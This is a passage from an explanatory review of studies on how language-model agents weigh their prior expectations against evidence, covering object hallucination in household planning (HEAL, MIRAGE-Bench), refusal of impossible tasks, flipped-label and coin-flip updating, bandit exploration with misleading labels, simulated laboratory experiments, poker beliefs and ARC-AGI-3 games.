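- Distractors: GPT-4o added up to three irrelevant household objects to the instruction, as in "Find the basket of clothes past the microwave". None of them was in the scene.
- Removal: the scene list omitted objects that the task needs.
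- Synonyms: the list used another name, such as "washer", while the instruction still said "washing machine".
- Contradiction: objects from an unrelated scene replaced the whole list, so that a request to do the laundry came with a table, a cupboard and a plate.

They tested 12 models in two simulators, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. Tasks in BEHAVIOR mostly specify where each object goes. VirtualHome includes less specific tasks, such as writing an email, where the model must infer that it needs a computer and a keyboard. Rates were generally lower in BEHAVIOR. The table gives C_O in VirtualHome as a percentage.

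| Model | Unaltered | Distractors | Removal | Synonyms | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3.7 | 25.6 | 20.4 | 17.0 | 38.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.4 | 27.1 | 31.7 | 16.2 | 52.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.6 | 26.4 | 36.6 | 13.1 | 50.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.5 | 12.8 | 22.8 | 8.0 | 37.6 |
| Mistral Large | 1.6 | 14.0 | 21.1 | 15.2 | 47.1 |
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 22.6 | 36.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1 | 2.2 | 16.6 | 31.0 | 14.4 |
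| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 0.5 | 0.6 | 22.4 | 5.7 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no thinking | 1.3 | 2.1 | 14.4 | 12.7 | 18.4 |
| Average, including three models not shown | 3.6 | 15.1 | 22.1 | 16.4 | 38.4 |

The paper's headline figure is that the altered prompts raise hallucination rates "up to 40×", but Chakraborty and colleagues do not specify which two rates they divided. GPT-4o's rate rose from 1.0% to 36.8%, a factor of about 37, while the Qwen model's rate in BEHAVIOR rose from 0.41% to 63.1%, a factor of about 150. Ratios over such small base rates are not very informative. On the averages in the table, contradiction raised the rate about elevenfold. None of these figures measures how often a robot would invent objects in ordinary use, where most instructions presumably fit the home.

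### What counts as an invention

Some of the counted errors are mild. A model that writes "washing machine" where the list has "washer" has not invented an object, although the mismatched name could stop the planning software. In one distractor case, the instruction was to shelve some books without bumping into the printer, and the model added the condition that the robot must not touch the printer, which no robot can violate in a room without one. The removal and contradiction cases are better evidence of invention.

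Even there, the model may have treated the list as incomplete. The researchers read the reasoning of two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In its reasoning, one model identified the washing machine as missing from the list, inferred from the laundry task that there was one, and included it. It had evidently processed the list, so the error did not come from losing that information.

Such an inference can be correct under the odds formula. Suppose that general knowledge and the instruction together favour a washing machine by 50 to 1, and that scene lists miss one real object in twenty. The machine's absence from the list multiplies the odds by 1/20, leaving them at 2.5 to 1 that it is there. HEAL's lists are complete because they define the scene, but a model used to incomplete descriptions might not treat them that way. A model unsure whether the machine is there should ask or go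 and look, rather than write a goal that assumes it is.

### Telling the model what is missing

The researchers tried two kinds of feedback on three small models in VirtualHome. General feedback told the model that its answer was inconsistent with the scene and asked it to refine the answer. Specific feedback named the absent objects. With distractors, P_O was 61% to 81% before feedback, 46% to 65% after general feedback, and 0% to 5% after specific feedback. With contradictory scenes, it was 66% to 71% before feedback, 55% to 61% after general feedback, and 25% to 42% after specific feedback.

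HEAL's best evidence that models disregard their context comes from cases where a model still writes "washing machine" after reading that the scene does not contain one, since an incomplete object list can't explain that error. However, the models were only told to improve their answers, not that they could decline. A model can drop a distractor and keep the task, but it can't fix its answer by refining the task when everything the task needs is missing.

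With distractors, giving three models images of the scene as well as a text description helped a little, lowering their P_O from 30–41% to 24–36%.

Models that stopped inventing objects often still planned badly. Told to turn on a washing machine that was not there, one turned on the shower. Another was told to pick up and stroke a cat. It observed that there was no cat and set the goal of picking up some trousers. Chakraborty and colleagues counted how often five of the larger models refused or left the goal empty in VirtualHome, among outputs that contained no invented object. With contradictory scenes, the rates were:

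- Gemini 2.0 Flash, 73.7%
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 66.4%
- Gemini 2.5 Flash, 43.3%
- Llama 3.3 70B, 19.0%
- Mistral Large, 17.3%

After removals, the rates were only 2.7% to 20.0%. The researchers treat 100% as ideal in both cases, which seems too strict for removals. If only the soap is missing, a robot might reasonably load the machine and report that the soap is missing.

Where the task remained feasible, these five models' goals were about as good as on unaltered prompts, where their F1 scores were only 26% to 43%. F1 combines the share of a model's goals that were right with the share of the right goals that it found.

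### Freezing an agent at a risky moment

MIRAGE-Bench tests for similar failures in agents that work with websites, office software and code. Zhang and colleagues classify hallucinated actions as unfaithful to the instructions (calling functions the agent made up), the interaction history (repeating a completed step) or the current observation (clicking a button that is not on the screen).

Agents rarely take the same path twice, which is why Zhang and colleagues freeze their runs. The full procedure has five steps:

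1. They run agents on tasks from existing benchmarks, some of them edited to make trouble likely.
2. They pick out by hand the steps at which the context contains both the risk and enough evidence for the right action.
3. They save everything the agent could read at that step.
4. A language model, o4-mini, writes further versions by changing part of the observation.
5. Each tested model reads the frozen context and produces one action, which o4-mini judges to be faithful, incomplete or hallucinated.

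Step 2 rules out uncollected evidence, because the agent already has what it needs. The setting most like the missing washing machine is the unreachable goal, such as filling in a form field that does not exist. The table gives the percentage of hallucinated actions for that setting, for cases where the screen had not changed as the agent expected, and for all settings combined.

| Model | Unreachable goal | Unexpected screen | All settings |
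|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 45.7 | 20.5 | 29.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.1 | 39.0 | 30.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.2 | 26.9 | 30.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 41.4 | 46.2 | 32.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 50.0 | 37.2 | 33.4 |
| GPT-4o | 59.3 | 38.5 | 33.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4 | 46.2 | 36.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57.1 | 39.7 | 38.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55.7 | 55.1 | 41.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 56.4 | 43.3 |
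| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.7 | 56.4 | 44.2 |

These results exclude two DeepSeek models because some of the frozen contexts were too long for them. Unreachable goals were the worst setting for nine of the eleven remaining models, while pop-up adverts led to hallucinated actions in at most 15% of cases. The rates apply to moments chosen because agents tend to fail at them, and the judge agreed with human labels on only 76% of a sample of 160.

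### Obedience or a prior about homes

The user asks for the washing machine to be turned on, and the model's training text links laundry with washing machines, so a model that writes this goal may be following either the instruction or the prior. *3D-VCD* (2026) cites HEAL as showing that agents over-rely on language priors. It proposes contrastive decoding for models that work with 3D scenes, a method related to the context-aware decoding used on documents. Chakraborty and colleagues put more weight on models' inability to say "no". Zhang and colleagues suspect that training for open-ended conversation encourages models to fill gaps with guesses. If they are right, much of the problem comes from post-training rather than pre-training.

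A control would vary separately whether the instruction names the absent object and whether that object is usual in the room. For a kitchen with neither a refrigerator nor an accordion, the four conditions could be:

| | Usual object | Unusual object |
|---|---|---|
| Named in the instruction | "Put the milk in the refrigerator" | "Put the milk next to the accordion" |
| Not named | "Put the milk somewhere cold"; does the goal include a refrigerator? | The same request; does the goal include an accordion? |

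If obedience causes the inventions, they should appear along the top row, and if a prior about kitchens causes them, they should appear down the left column. Neither study ran this test. HEAL's distractors are irrelevant to the task, but they are common household objects, so the prior still has some influence. Its removal cases could partly answer the question, because a task like writing an email may need a keyboard that the instruction never mentions, but Chakraborty and colleagues do not report those cases separately.

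In one suggestive example from MIRAGE-Bench, an agent is trying to get a list of meeting participants when a colleague asks it which department organised the meeting. The answer is not in the agent's context. DeepSeek-chat answered that the Engineering department did, while Gemini 2.5 Flash asked the user. A push to be helpful could explain why DeepSeek-chat answered at all, but "Engineering" probably came from its prior about companies.

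A newer study fills in another part of the table. Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026), in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, showed models photographs from robotics datasets with instructions that a robot should not carry out as given. For 1,250 of these instructions, they chose an absent object that would be surprising in that kind of scene, so that the prior about the room counted against it. The models declined or asked for clarification at these rates:

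- GPT-5.4, 10.4%
- Qwen 3.5 27B, 23.2%
- Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, 31.7%
- Llama 4 Maverick, 47.7%
- Claude Sonnet 4.6, 59.4%
- Gemini 2.5 Flash, 75.2%

Four of the six usually went ahead even though they had no reason to expect the object in that room. This favours obedience as the explanation, or at least a habit of acting on whatever the user says. The prior could still contribute, because Yeke and colleagues had no matching set of plausible absent objects for comparison. Going ahead also doesn't always mean that a model has invented the object. Some of GPT-5.4's responses proposed to scan the desk for a missing note and then pick it up, which is a reasonable plan if one photograph doesn't show the whole room.

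A robot can also reach for a missing object out of habit, without following its instruction. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a robot policy trained to put salad dressing in a basket. When the researchers removed the bottle, the arm still reached for the place where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with a meaningless string of letters, the arm made almost the same movement as before. However, the policy had memorised this movement from training on the task, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of a language model's pre-training.

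### Permission to refuse

If models act mainly because the prompt asks them to, they should refuse much more often when given permission. Under Yeke and colleagues' default prompt, the robot had to say what it would do to complete the task. Adding a policy on when to abstain raised abstention from 18.2% to 90.8% for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 and from 15.4% to 88.3% for GPT-5.4 Mini, over a sample of 1,000 instructions of all kinds. As in the document tests, a short instruction reversed a tendency that had looked fixed.

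More reasoning didn't help. GPT-5.4 Mini abstained on 12.7% of the missing objects with reasoning off and on 4.6% at the highest setting. HEAL reports a similar result for Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose hallucination rate in contradictory scenes was 18.4% without thinking and 36.0% with it. Yeke and colleagues suggest that more reasoning lets a model find more workarounds.

Every instruction in this test calls for a refusal, as do the impossible requests that Wu and colleagues collected, so the scores can't show whether prompting also caused needless refusals. *VLN-NF* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by pairing each feasible instruction with one that names a plausible but absent object in the same room. The agent must walk through a simulated building to the room, search it, and report whether the object is there. When the researchers gave an existing navigation system a "not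 found" option and trained it on example searches, it tended to give up too early.

Absence is also harder to establish here than in HEAL, because the agent has no list of the room's contents. The main score multiplies four things: whether the agent reached the room, whether its verdict was right, what share of the room's objects came into view, and how close its search path was in length to a reference route. An agent that reports "not found" from the doorway therefore gets little credit even when it is right, because it has seen few of the room's objects. The best system scored 6.1 out of 100, the trained navigator 4.2, and two agents built on language models 1.0 and 1.5.

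## Choosing between labelled options

An agent that chooses repeatedly between a few named options, and sees the reward after each choice, has to decide when it has explored enough. This is a simpler version of the decision a robot faces when it searches a room for a missing object. Experimenters set the rewards, so they can calculate how much evidence should overturn a mistaken prior and check whether the agent ever collects that much.

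### How much evidence it takes

Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 80% of the time, and the prior odds are 99 to 1 that it is fair. In the odds formula, each head multiplies the odds of the biased coin by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each tail multiplies them by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If the coin is in fact biased, the log odds rise with each flip by an average of

0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4 ≈ 0.193

The log odds start at −ln 99 ≈ −4.60, so their expected value reaches zero, or even odds, after 4.60/0.193 ≈ 24 flips. Individual runs vary a good deal. After 20 heads and 5 tails, the biased coin is slightly ahead, but after 19 heads and 6 tails, the fair coin still leads by about 3 to 1.

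An observer who counts each flip at half its value (w = 0.5) needs about 48 flips, and so does one who counts each flip fully but starts from odds of 9,801 to 1, the square of 99. The two can be distinguished only by how fast their log odds rise, which is half as fast for the first observer.

### Coins and flipped labels

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, looked for this kind of updating in small open models such as Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral 7B. They first measured the prior by having the models complete sentences like "I flipped a coin and it landed on", and every model favoured heads. Stating the coin's bias in the prompt had little effect on models without post-training, which mostly kept giving heads a probability of 60% to 80%. Post-trained versions did somewhat better, mainly for coins that always or never land heads.

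Example flips worked better than the statement. Three of them improved the predictions noticeably, although even 100 did not bring the models all the way to the true bias. In another test, the coin changed halfway through 100 flips, from 75% heads to 25%. The researchers described the models' predictions with two running counts, α for heads and β for tails, and an estimated chance of heads of α/(α + β). After each flip, both counts shrink by a factor γ, and the side that came up gains 1:

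α ← γα + 1 if heads, β ← γβ + 1 if tails

With γ = 1, this is Bayes' rule for a coin that never changes. A γ slightly below 1 fitted the models much better, so older flips counted for less. If γ were 0.9, the two counts would settle at a total of 10, and the model would act as though it had seen only about ten flips.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models update roughly as Bayes' rule requires and that most of their errors come from a poor starting point. This doesn't obviously explain why 100 examples were not enough, since their formula gives less and less weight to the starting counts, as it does to old flips. The models are also small by current standards, and the researchers read the models' probabilities directly, without letting them reason.

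A model is unlikely to have a strong prior about a coin. In the flipped-label experiments of 2023, the evidence contradicts the meaning of a word, such as when the prompt labels every positive review "negative". *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* scores the answers against the usual labels, so a model that ignores the examples keeps a high score, one that follows them falls towards 0%, and one that does neither ends up near chance. The largest models fell below chance, but the GPT-3 models fell only to chance. The GPT-3 result roughly matches the point after 24 coin flips in the odds formula, where the evidence has cancelled the prior but not overturned it.

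Instruction tuning, a form of post-training that teaches models to follow instructions, made models worse at following flipped labels. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes restoring this ability by training models on tasks with arbitrary symbols as labels. The models then followed flipped labels on some datasets, even though the training had included none.

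Newer small models still struggle to learn the inverted meaning from a few examples. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports an override rate of exactly zero over thousands of predictions by open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters. These models did partly follow the flipped examples, so the exact zero probably depends on how the researchers defined an override. A few examples may also be too little evidence against a word's ordinary meaning.

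### Updating correctly and choosing badly

In all these experiments, the evidence is already in the prompt. An agent often has to collect its own evidence, and the standard problem for studying this is the multi-armed bandit, named after a row of slot machines. Each option, or arm, gives a random reward with an unknown average. In each round, the agent picks one arm and sees only that arm's reward. It can exploit by choosing the arm that looks best so far, or explore by trying another arm to learn about it.

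A greedy agent, which always exploits, can get stuck even if it updates its beliefs perfectly. Suppose the shop's agent picks one of two couriers each day. Courier A is a famous company that delivers on time with probability 0.3, and courier B is an unknown one that delivers on time with probability 0.7. The agent's prior for A is Beta(18, 2), which is equivalent to 18 punctual deliveries and 2 late ones, so its first estimate is 18/20 = 0.9. Its prior for B is Beta(2, 18), which gives an estimate of 0.1.

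After n deliveries by A, of which k were on time, Bayes' rule gives

estimate for A = (18 + k) / (20 + n)

On average, A's estimate falls to 0.60 after 20 deliveries, 0.40 after 100 and 0.31 after 1,000. It settles near the true value of 0.3, while B's estimate stays at 0.1 because the agent has no new data on B. Even if every delivery were late, A's estimate would take 160 deliveries to fall to 0.1. In practice, the agent never tries B. If it did, B's estimate would average (2 + 0.7m)/(20 + m) after m tries, which passes A's true value of 0.3 when m exceeds 10.

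The agent failed here because it left evidence uncollected. This was not an override, since the agent gave every delivery its full weight (w = 1). A higher w would only have lowered the estimate for A to 0.3 sooner.

Two standard algorithms avoid this trap. UCB1 (for "upper confidence bound") tries every arm once and then chooses the arm with the highest value of

x̄ + √(2 ln t / n)

where x̄ is the arm's average reward, n is how often the agent has tried it, and t is the number of rounds so far. The second term grows for neglected arms, so the algorithm returns to them eventually. Thompson sampling draws a random value from the agent's belief about each arm and picks the arm with the highest draw. With the couriers, once A's estimate is near 0.3, a draw for B exceeds 0.3 in about one round in a hundred. The agent would find the better courier, but its confident prior would delay this considerably.

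Early tests found that language models behaved much like the greedy agent. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024), Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a choice of buttons. In the main version, one of five buttons gave a reward 60% of the time and each of the others 40%. With a basic prompt, GPT-4 never chose the best button after the early rounds in more than 60% of its runs. The only setup that worked reliably was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, step-by-step reasoning, and a summary of each button's average reward. Nothing about the buttons suggested which was best, so a model can fail to explore even without a misleading prior. *Failing to Explore* (2026) reports the same tendency in other tasks. When looking for the highest point on a curve, models often committed early to a lower peak and spent most of their remaining tries near it.

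### Labels that favour the wrong arm

Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, studied what happens when the arms do have suggestive names. Their bandit has three arms and lasts ten turns, and in the basic version each arm always pays the same amount. They used four kinds of label, shown here with examples:

| Kind of label | Pays 75 | Pays 50 | Pays 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | Productive Grassland | Rocky Hills | Arid Desert |
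| Rank | Highest Reward | Intermediate Reward | Lowest Reward |
| Sentiment | Phenomenal | Typical | Repulsive |
| Neutral | f4tjo5 | 88pdak | 4y11s9 |

These labels are helpful, but in the misleading version the best and worst arms swap names, so the desert yields a reward of 75 and the grassland 25. The prompt presents the task as an explicit bandit problem, as a farmer choosing a field, or as choosing clothing to recommend on a shop website. At every turn, it lists each arm with the number of times the model has chosen it and its average reward so far.

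The researchers tested OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, with ten runs per condition. They measured regret, the reward an agent misses by not always choosing the best arm, on a scale from 0 (always chose the best arm) to 1 (always chose the worst). An agent that tries each arm once and then stays with the best one misses 25 + 50 = 75 points out of a possible 500, which gives a regret of 0.15, the same as UCB1's.

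| Model and labels | Farm, helpful | Farm, misleading | Clothing, helpful | Clothing, misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, rank | 0.03 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3, world knowledge | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3, sentiment | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3, neutral | 0.15 | – | 0.16 | – |
| OLMo, rank | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo, world knowledge | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.91 |
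| OLMo, sentiment | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| OLMo, neutral | 0.47 | – | 0.47 | – |
| Gemini, rank | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Gemini, world knowledge | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.56 |
| Gemini, sentiment | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Gemini, neutral | 0.15 | – | 0.15 | – |

Neutral labels have only one column per scenario because they can't mislead. With helpful labels, models often beat UCB1, since a model that goes straight to the best arm loses no reward by trying the others. Misleading labels could lead to very poor choices. In the clothing scenario, OLMo chose the arm called "Highest Reward" on all ten turns of all ten runs, although it was the worst of the three.

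The labels affected regret largely through their effect on exploration. On the farm, Qwen3 tried all three fields in every run when the names were neutral, but averaged 2.5 fields with helpful world-knowledge names and 1.6 with helpful ranks. When the labels were misleading, the low rewards made it explore slightly more than with helpful ones, and it averaged 2.9 fields with world-knowledge names and 2.1 with ranks.

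OLMo explored little whatever the labels were. With neutral names on the farm, it tried only 1.4 fields on average and had a regret of 0.47. An agent that picked a field at random and never left it would have an average regret of 0.50. The labels mainly determined which field OLMo kept choosing.

The rank labels are weak evidence about pre-training priors, because "Highest Reward" is in effect a statement in the prompt. A model that follows the label is following its context, and a steady reward of 25 does not contradict the label if the model has not seen the other arms' rewards. Following the label can even be the better choice in a ten-turn game. Trying "Lowest Reward" once, on the second turn, loses 50 points if the labels are correct and gains 450 if someone has swapped them. With these rewards, which are not available to the model in advance, the test is worthwhile only if the chance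 of a swap exceeds 10%.

The world-knowledge labels are a better test, because only general knowledge links grassland with good harvests. Labels barely affected Gemini except in the clothing scenario, where its regret rose to 0.56. That scenario's prompt also described the user's preferences and the climate, so a heavy parka that gave the highest reward in warm weather contradicted the prompt as well as the prior. Austin and colleagues suggest that Gemini may rely more on world knowledge as tasks get harder. One scenario is weak evidence for this, and Gemini also had an advantage over the other models, which could use only 150 tokens for thinking.

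Most of these failures resemble the greedy agent with two couriers. The models had data showing that the arm they favoured returned 25, but none on the arm that returned 75. A few results point to a second problem. Qwen3 tried nearly all the fields in the misleading world-knowledge condition on the farm, yet its regret of 0.28 was almost twice that of UCB1, so it must have found the best field late or failed to stay with it. The format of the reward history also matters, since Qwen3's regret in that condition rose to 0.82 when the prompt listed raw past rewards instead of averages.

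### Negative rewards

Subtracting 100 from every reward turns 75, 50 and 25 into −25, −50 and −75. This doesn't change the differences between the arms or the best strategy, but the models explored much more. On the farm with misleading world-knowledge names, OLMo went from trying 1.1 fields to 2.8, and its regret fell from 0.97 to 0.27. Qwen3's regret with misleading ranks in the clothing scenario fell from 0.90 to 0.15. Gemini already tried every arm in most conditions, so negative rewards could add little exploration.

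To test whether the sign or the size of the reward mattered, Austin and colleagues fixed the model's first choice on the arm with the most attractive label and varied its reward from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.1. OLMo and Qwen3 became far more likely to switch as soon as the reward fell below zero, but its size had no consistent effect. Gemini showed the effect of sign only with world-knowledge labels in the clothing scenario.

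The researchers attribute this to a scale of rewards that the model learned to expect in pre-training, on which a negative reward means that something has gone wrong. If so, the model has a prior about numbers as well as names. A greedy agent that valued every untried arm at zero would behave the same way, staying with any arm that gave a positive reward and leaving any arm that gave a negative one. A prompt that showed 0 as the average of an untried arm would encourage the model to value it at zero, so the wording of the record could contribute to the effect.

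### Overreaction in simulated laboratories

The bandit results might suggest that models cling to what they expect, but a study of scientific experiments found the opposite. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi 2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 choose experiments in seven problems from chemistry, biology and materials science. In one, the goal was to find the best combination of base, ligand, solvent, concentration and temperature for a reaction. Published data supplied the results. The models chose ten batches of 3 to 10 candidates and saw the outcome of each batch before they chose the next. The researchers wrote three versions of every prompt:

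- The default prompt gave the real names and, for most problems, chemical descriptors such as size and charge.
- The alias prompt replaced names with labels such as "ligand_1" but kept the descriptors.
- The blind prompt removed the chemistry and called the options by unrelated words, such as "birch" or "Lamborghini".

Knowing the chemistry helped the models about as much as one extra batch of data, compared with the blind prompt, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.2 to 2.6 batches, so there may be no benefit. No setup beat the best statistical method on average, though the models beat it on two of the seven problems. Scores with the default and alias prompts were often similar, so Akke and colleagues infer that the models reasoned from the descriptors and did not simply recall facts about named compounds. However, the alias prompt kept the names of the amino acids in the three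 protein and peptide problems, so those problems are a weak test of that inference.

To distinguish entrenchment from overreaction, the researchers needed to know what the models believed. They had another language model estimate these beliefs from the reasoning text, and also derived them from the candidates the models chose. They then used the fact that an agent following Bayes' rule cannot predict which way its next result will move its belief. Suppose the results so far justify an 80% belief that a certain ligand is in the best candidate. An agent that overreacts and moves to 95% will on average come back down as more results arrive. An agent that stays too close to a lower prior and only reaches 60% will on average keep rising.

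The Martingale score measures this as the slope of belief changes against current beliefs. It is zero for a Bayesian agent, negative for one that overreacts and positive for one that is entrenched. A second measure compares how far beliefs move with how much uncertainty falls. Both measures indicated overreaction with all three prompts and at every step. Beliefs moved about three times as far after the first batch as after later ones, which suggests that the first results displaced most of the prior.

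Akke and colleagues corrected both measures for noise, which would otherwise make even a Bayesian agent appear to overreact. The estimates still treat each ingredient separately, so they can't represent a belief that a temperature works well with only one ligand.

A model can overreact to the results it has seen and still be harmed by its prior, because it gets no results for an option it avoids because of that prior. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 consistently avoided the best ligand, with and without reasoning or tools.

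The models also explored poorly for a reason unrelated to chemistry. They chose candidates very similar to those already in the prompt, even though 92% of their reasoning texts mentioned exploration. The researchers call this "context-stickiness". To test it, they removed the list of past results from the prompts of agents that had a statistical tool, so the agents could access the data only through the tool. The agents then chose much more uncertain candidates, about as uncertain as those Thompson sampling would pick. Their overall results did not clearly change, probably because wide exploration helps on some problems and hurts on others.

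### Large updates in poker

In one study of poker, a language model's belief updates were both too large and poorly aimed. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain collected 1,084 beliefs from Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model, in two-player games. They compared these beliefs with two calculated references, one based on the cards alone and one that also accounted for the opponent's actions.

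The model gave "trash" hands a 17% probability, while the reference gave them 66%. People probably write more about strong hands than worthless ones, which might explain the model's prior. The model's updates were three to six times as large as they should have been and barely correlated with the strength of the evidence (about 0.06).

Ilanyan and Jain call this "belief inertia" because the beliefs stayed slightly closer to the reference that ignores the opponent's actions. No single value of w describes these updates, which were large but hardly depended on the evidence. A low w, which the term suggests, would produce small updates in the right direction. The biochemistry models also overreacted, but their choices evidently did depend on the data. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) covers three families of open models in three kinds of game and reports that their updates drift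 further from Bayes' rule as repeated games go on.

### Hiding names and forcing exploration

If a label misleads an agent, the system's designer can hide the label, warn the agent about labels, or tell it to explore. Austin and colleagues tested all of these. They warned the model that action names "may be misleading", and in a longer version added "Make sure to explore". The table gives the average points missed, out of 500, in the clothing scenario with world-knowledge or neutral labels.

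| Model and labels | No addition | Warning | Warning and instruction to explore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, helpful | 22.5 | 27.5 | 77.5 |
| Qwen3, misleading | 432.5 | 395.0 | 250.0 |
| Qwen3, neutral | 80.0 | 102.5 | 80.0 |
| OLMo, helpful | 35.0 | 45.0 | 60.0 |
| OLMo, misleading | 455.0 | 452.5 | 205.0 |
| OLMo, neutral | 237.5 | 285.0 | 107.5 |
| Gemini, helpful | 35.0 | 58.3 | 80.0 |
| Gemini, misleading | 277.5 | 90.0 | 125.0 |
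| Gemini, neutral | 75.0 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

Whether to hide the names depends on how often they mislead. Let q be the share of tasks with misleading labels, and let L_h, L_m and L_n be the losses with helpful, misleading and neutral labels. Hiding the names reduces the average loss if

q > (L_n − L_h) / (L_m − L_h)

The first column of the table gives a threshold of about 14% for Qwen3, 16% for Gemini and 48% for OLMo. These figures are rough because each condition had only ten runs. OLMo gains little from neutral names because it still sticks to one arm, which is now a random one. The instruction to explore helped it more. With the names visible, the full addition to the prompt made OLMo do 25 points worse when the names were helpful and 250 points better when they were misleading. The warning alone worked better for Gemini, probably because the instruction made it keep exploring after it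 had seen every arm.

Akke and colleagues found that an explicit instruction to explore changed none of their measures of exploration. The number of options may explain why this differs from the bandit result. The bandit prompt lists three arms and shows which ones the model has not tried, whereas the laboratory problems have between 301 and 159,129 candidates.

A third study supports this explanation. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five models a fixed number of noisy measurements to make on invented data and on real protein data, scrambled so that memory could not help. Three of the models used most of their measurements on candidates they had already tested. Giving the models a list of untried candidates reduced the re-testing, and on the protein data it helped two of them make much better final choices.

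Training can also encourage agents to explore. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), agents trained only to complete household tasks in a text-based simulator did much worse when the researchers altered the environment. Performance fell much less for agents whose training also rewarded exploration. The drop came from action sequences memorised during training on the task, so the result provides little evidence about pre-training priors.

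An agent can be forced to try every option when there are three arms, but not when there are 159,129 protein variants and only 100 measurements. It then has to narrow the search, and it can use the options' names to do so. Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, found that language models were worse than a simple linear regression at choosing the best option from data, but useful for suggesting candidates when there were many options with meaningful names. Hiding those names would remove the models' main advantage, much as renaming the actions in Blocksworld took away helpful information.

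A system can instead keep the prior and reduce its weight. Akke and colleagues note that several successful systems convert the language model's expectations into scores and let a statistical method choose the experiments. In the courier example, Beta(1.8, 0.2) and Beta(0.2, 1.8) have the same averages as the original priors, 0.9 and 0.1, but each counts for two deliveries instead of twenty. The agent would still start with the famous courier. Once A's estimate had settled near 0.3, an agent using Thompson sampling would try the unknown courier in about one round in eight instead of one in a hundred.

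## Unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3

In the bandit tests, the agent had a list of options and saw a reward after each choice. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small computer games released in March 2026, offers no such help. The games have no stated rules or goal, and no names that could guide or mislead a player. An agent must play to learn what its controls do and what counts as winning, so it can apply any expectations from training only to how a game looks and behaves.

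### A game without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of 135 games made by the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests of general intelligence. The foundation publishes 25 of them, uses 55 "semi-private" ones for official tests of commercial models, and keeps 55 for a competition. Each turn, the agent receives a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and either presses one of five keys, clicks a cell, or uses undo. The game doesn't change until the agent acts. The first level of each game is easy and serves as a tutorial. From the original prompt, the model learned little more than that it was playing a game, that its goal was to win, and that it would see its whole reply again on the next turn.

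The designers avoided letters, numbers, conventions such as green for "go", and similarities to existing games. A player needs to know only basic facts about the world, such as that objects persist and things fall. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that every game met this threshold, so a typical person may not solve them all.

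The score rewards efficiency. If the median successful tester needed h actions for a level and the agent needed a, the agent's score for that level is

(h / a)²

with a small bonus for beating the human figure. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the tester gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15. An agent that cleared only the first level of every such game, at half the human efficiency, would score 0.25 × 1/15, or about 1.7%. A score below 1% is therefore compatible with some understanding of the games.

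### Three kinds of failure

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on the public games to find out why models scored so low. On the semi-private games, GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 had scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's staff wrote a winning strategy for each game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. They describe three kinds of failure but don't report how often each occurred.

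The most common failure was that the model observed something correctly but never turned it into a rule for the whole game. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a bucket the right way and dip it in paint to reproduce a target picture. Opus had identified by its fourth step that one key rotated the bucket and by its sixth that another poured paint. It never combined the two facts, and it scored zero.

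Models also mistook the games for ones they knew. They named Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban, Pong, Boulder Dash and several others, then chose actions that suited the games they had named.

In some runs, the agent cleared a level without learning how the game worked. In ka59, Opus finished the first level in 37 actions despite wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required matching shapes and pushing, but Opus kept clicking on the targets to "fill" them and never recovered. By the odds formula, a win that was about equally likely whether or not clicks teleported the character has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it should hardly have raised Opus's confidence in teleporting. The plan for the second level was a planning hallucination because it relied on an effect that clicking did not have.

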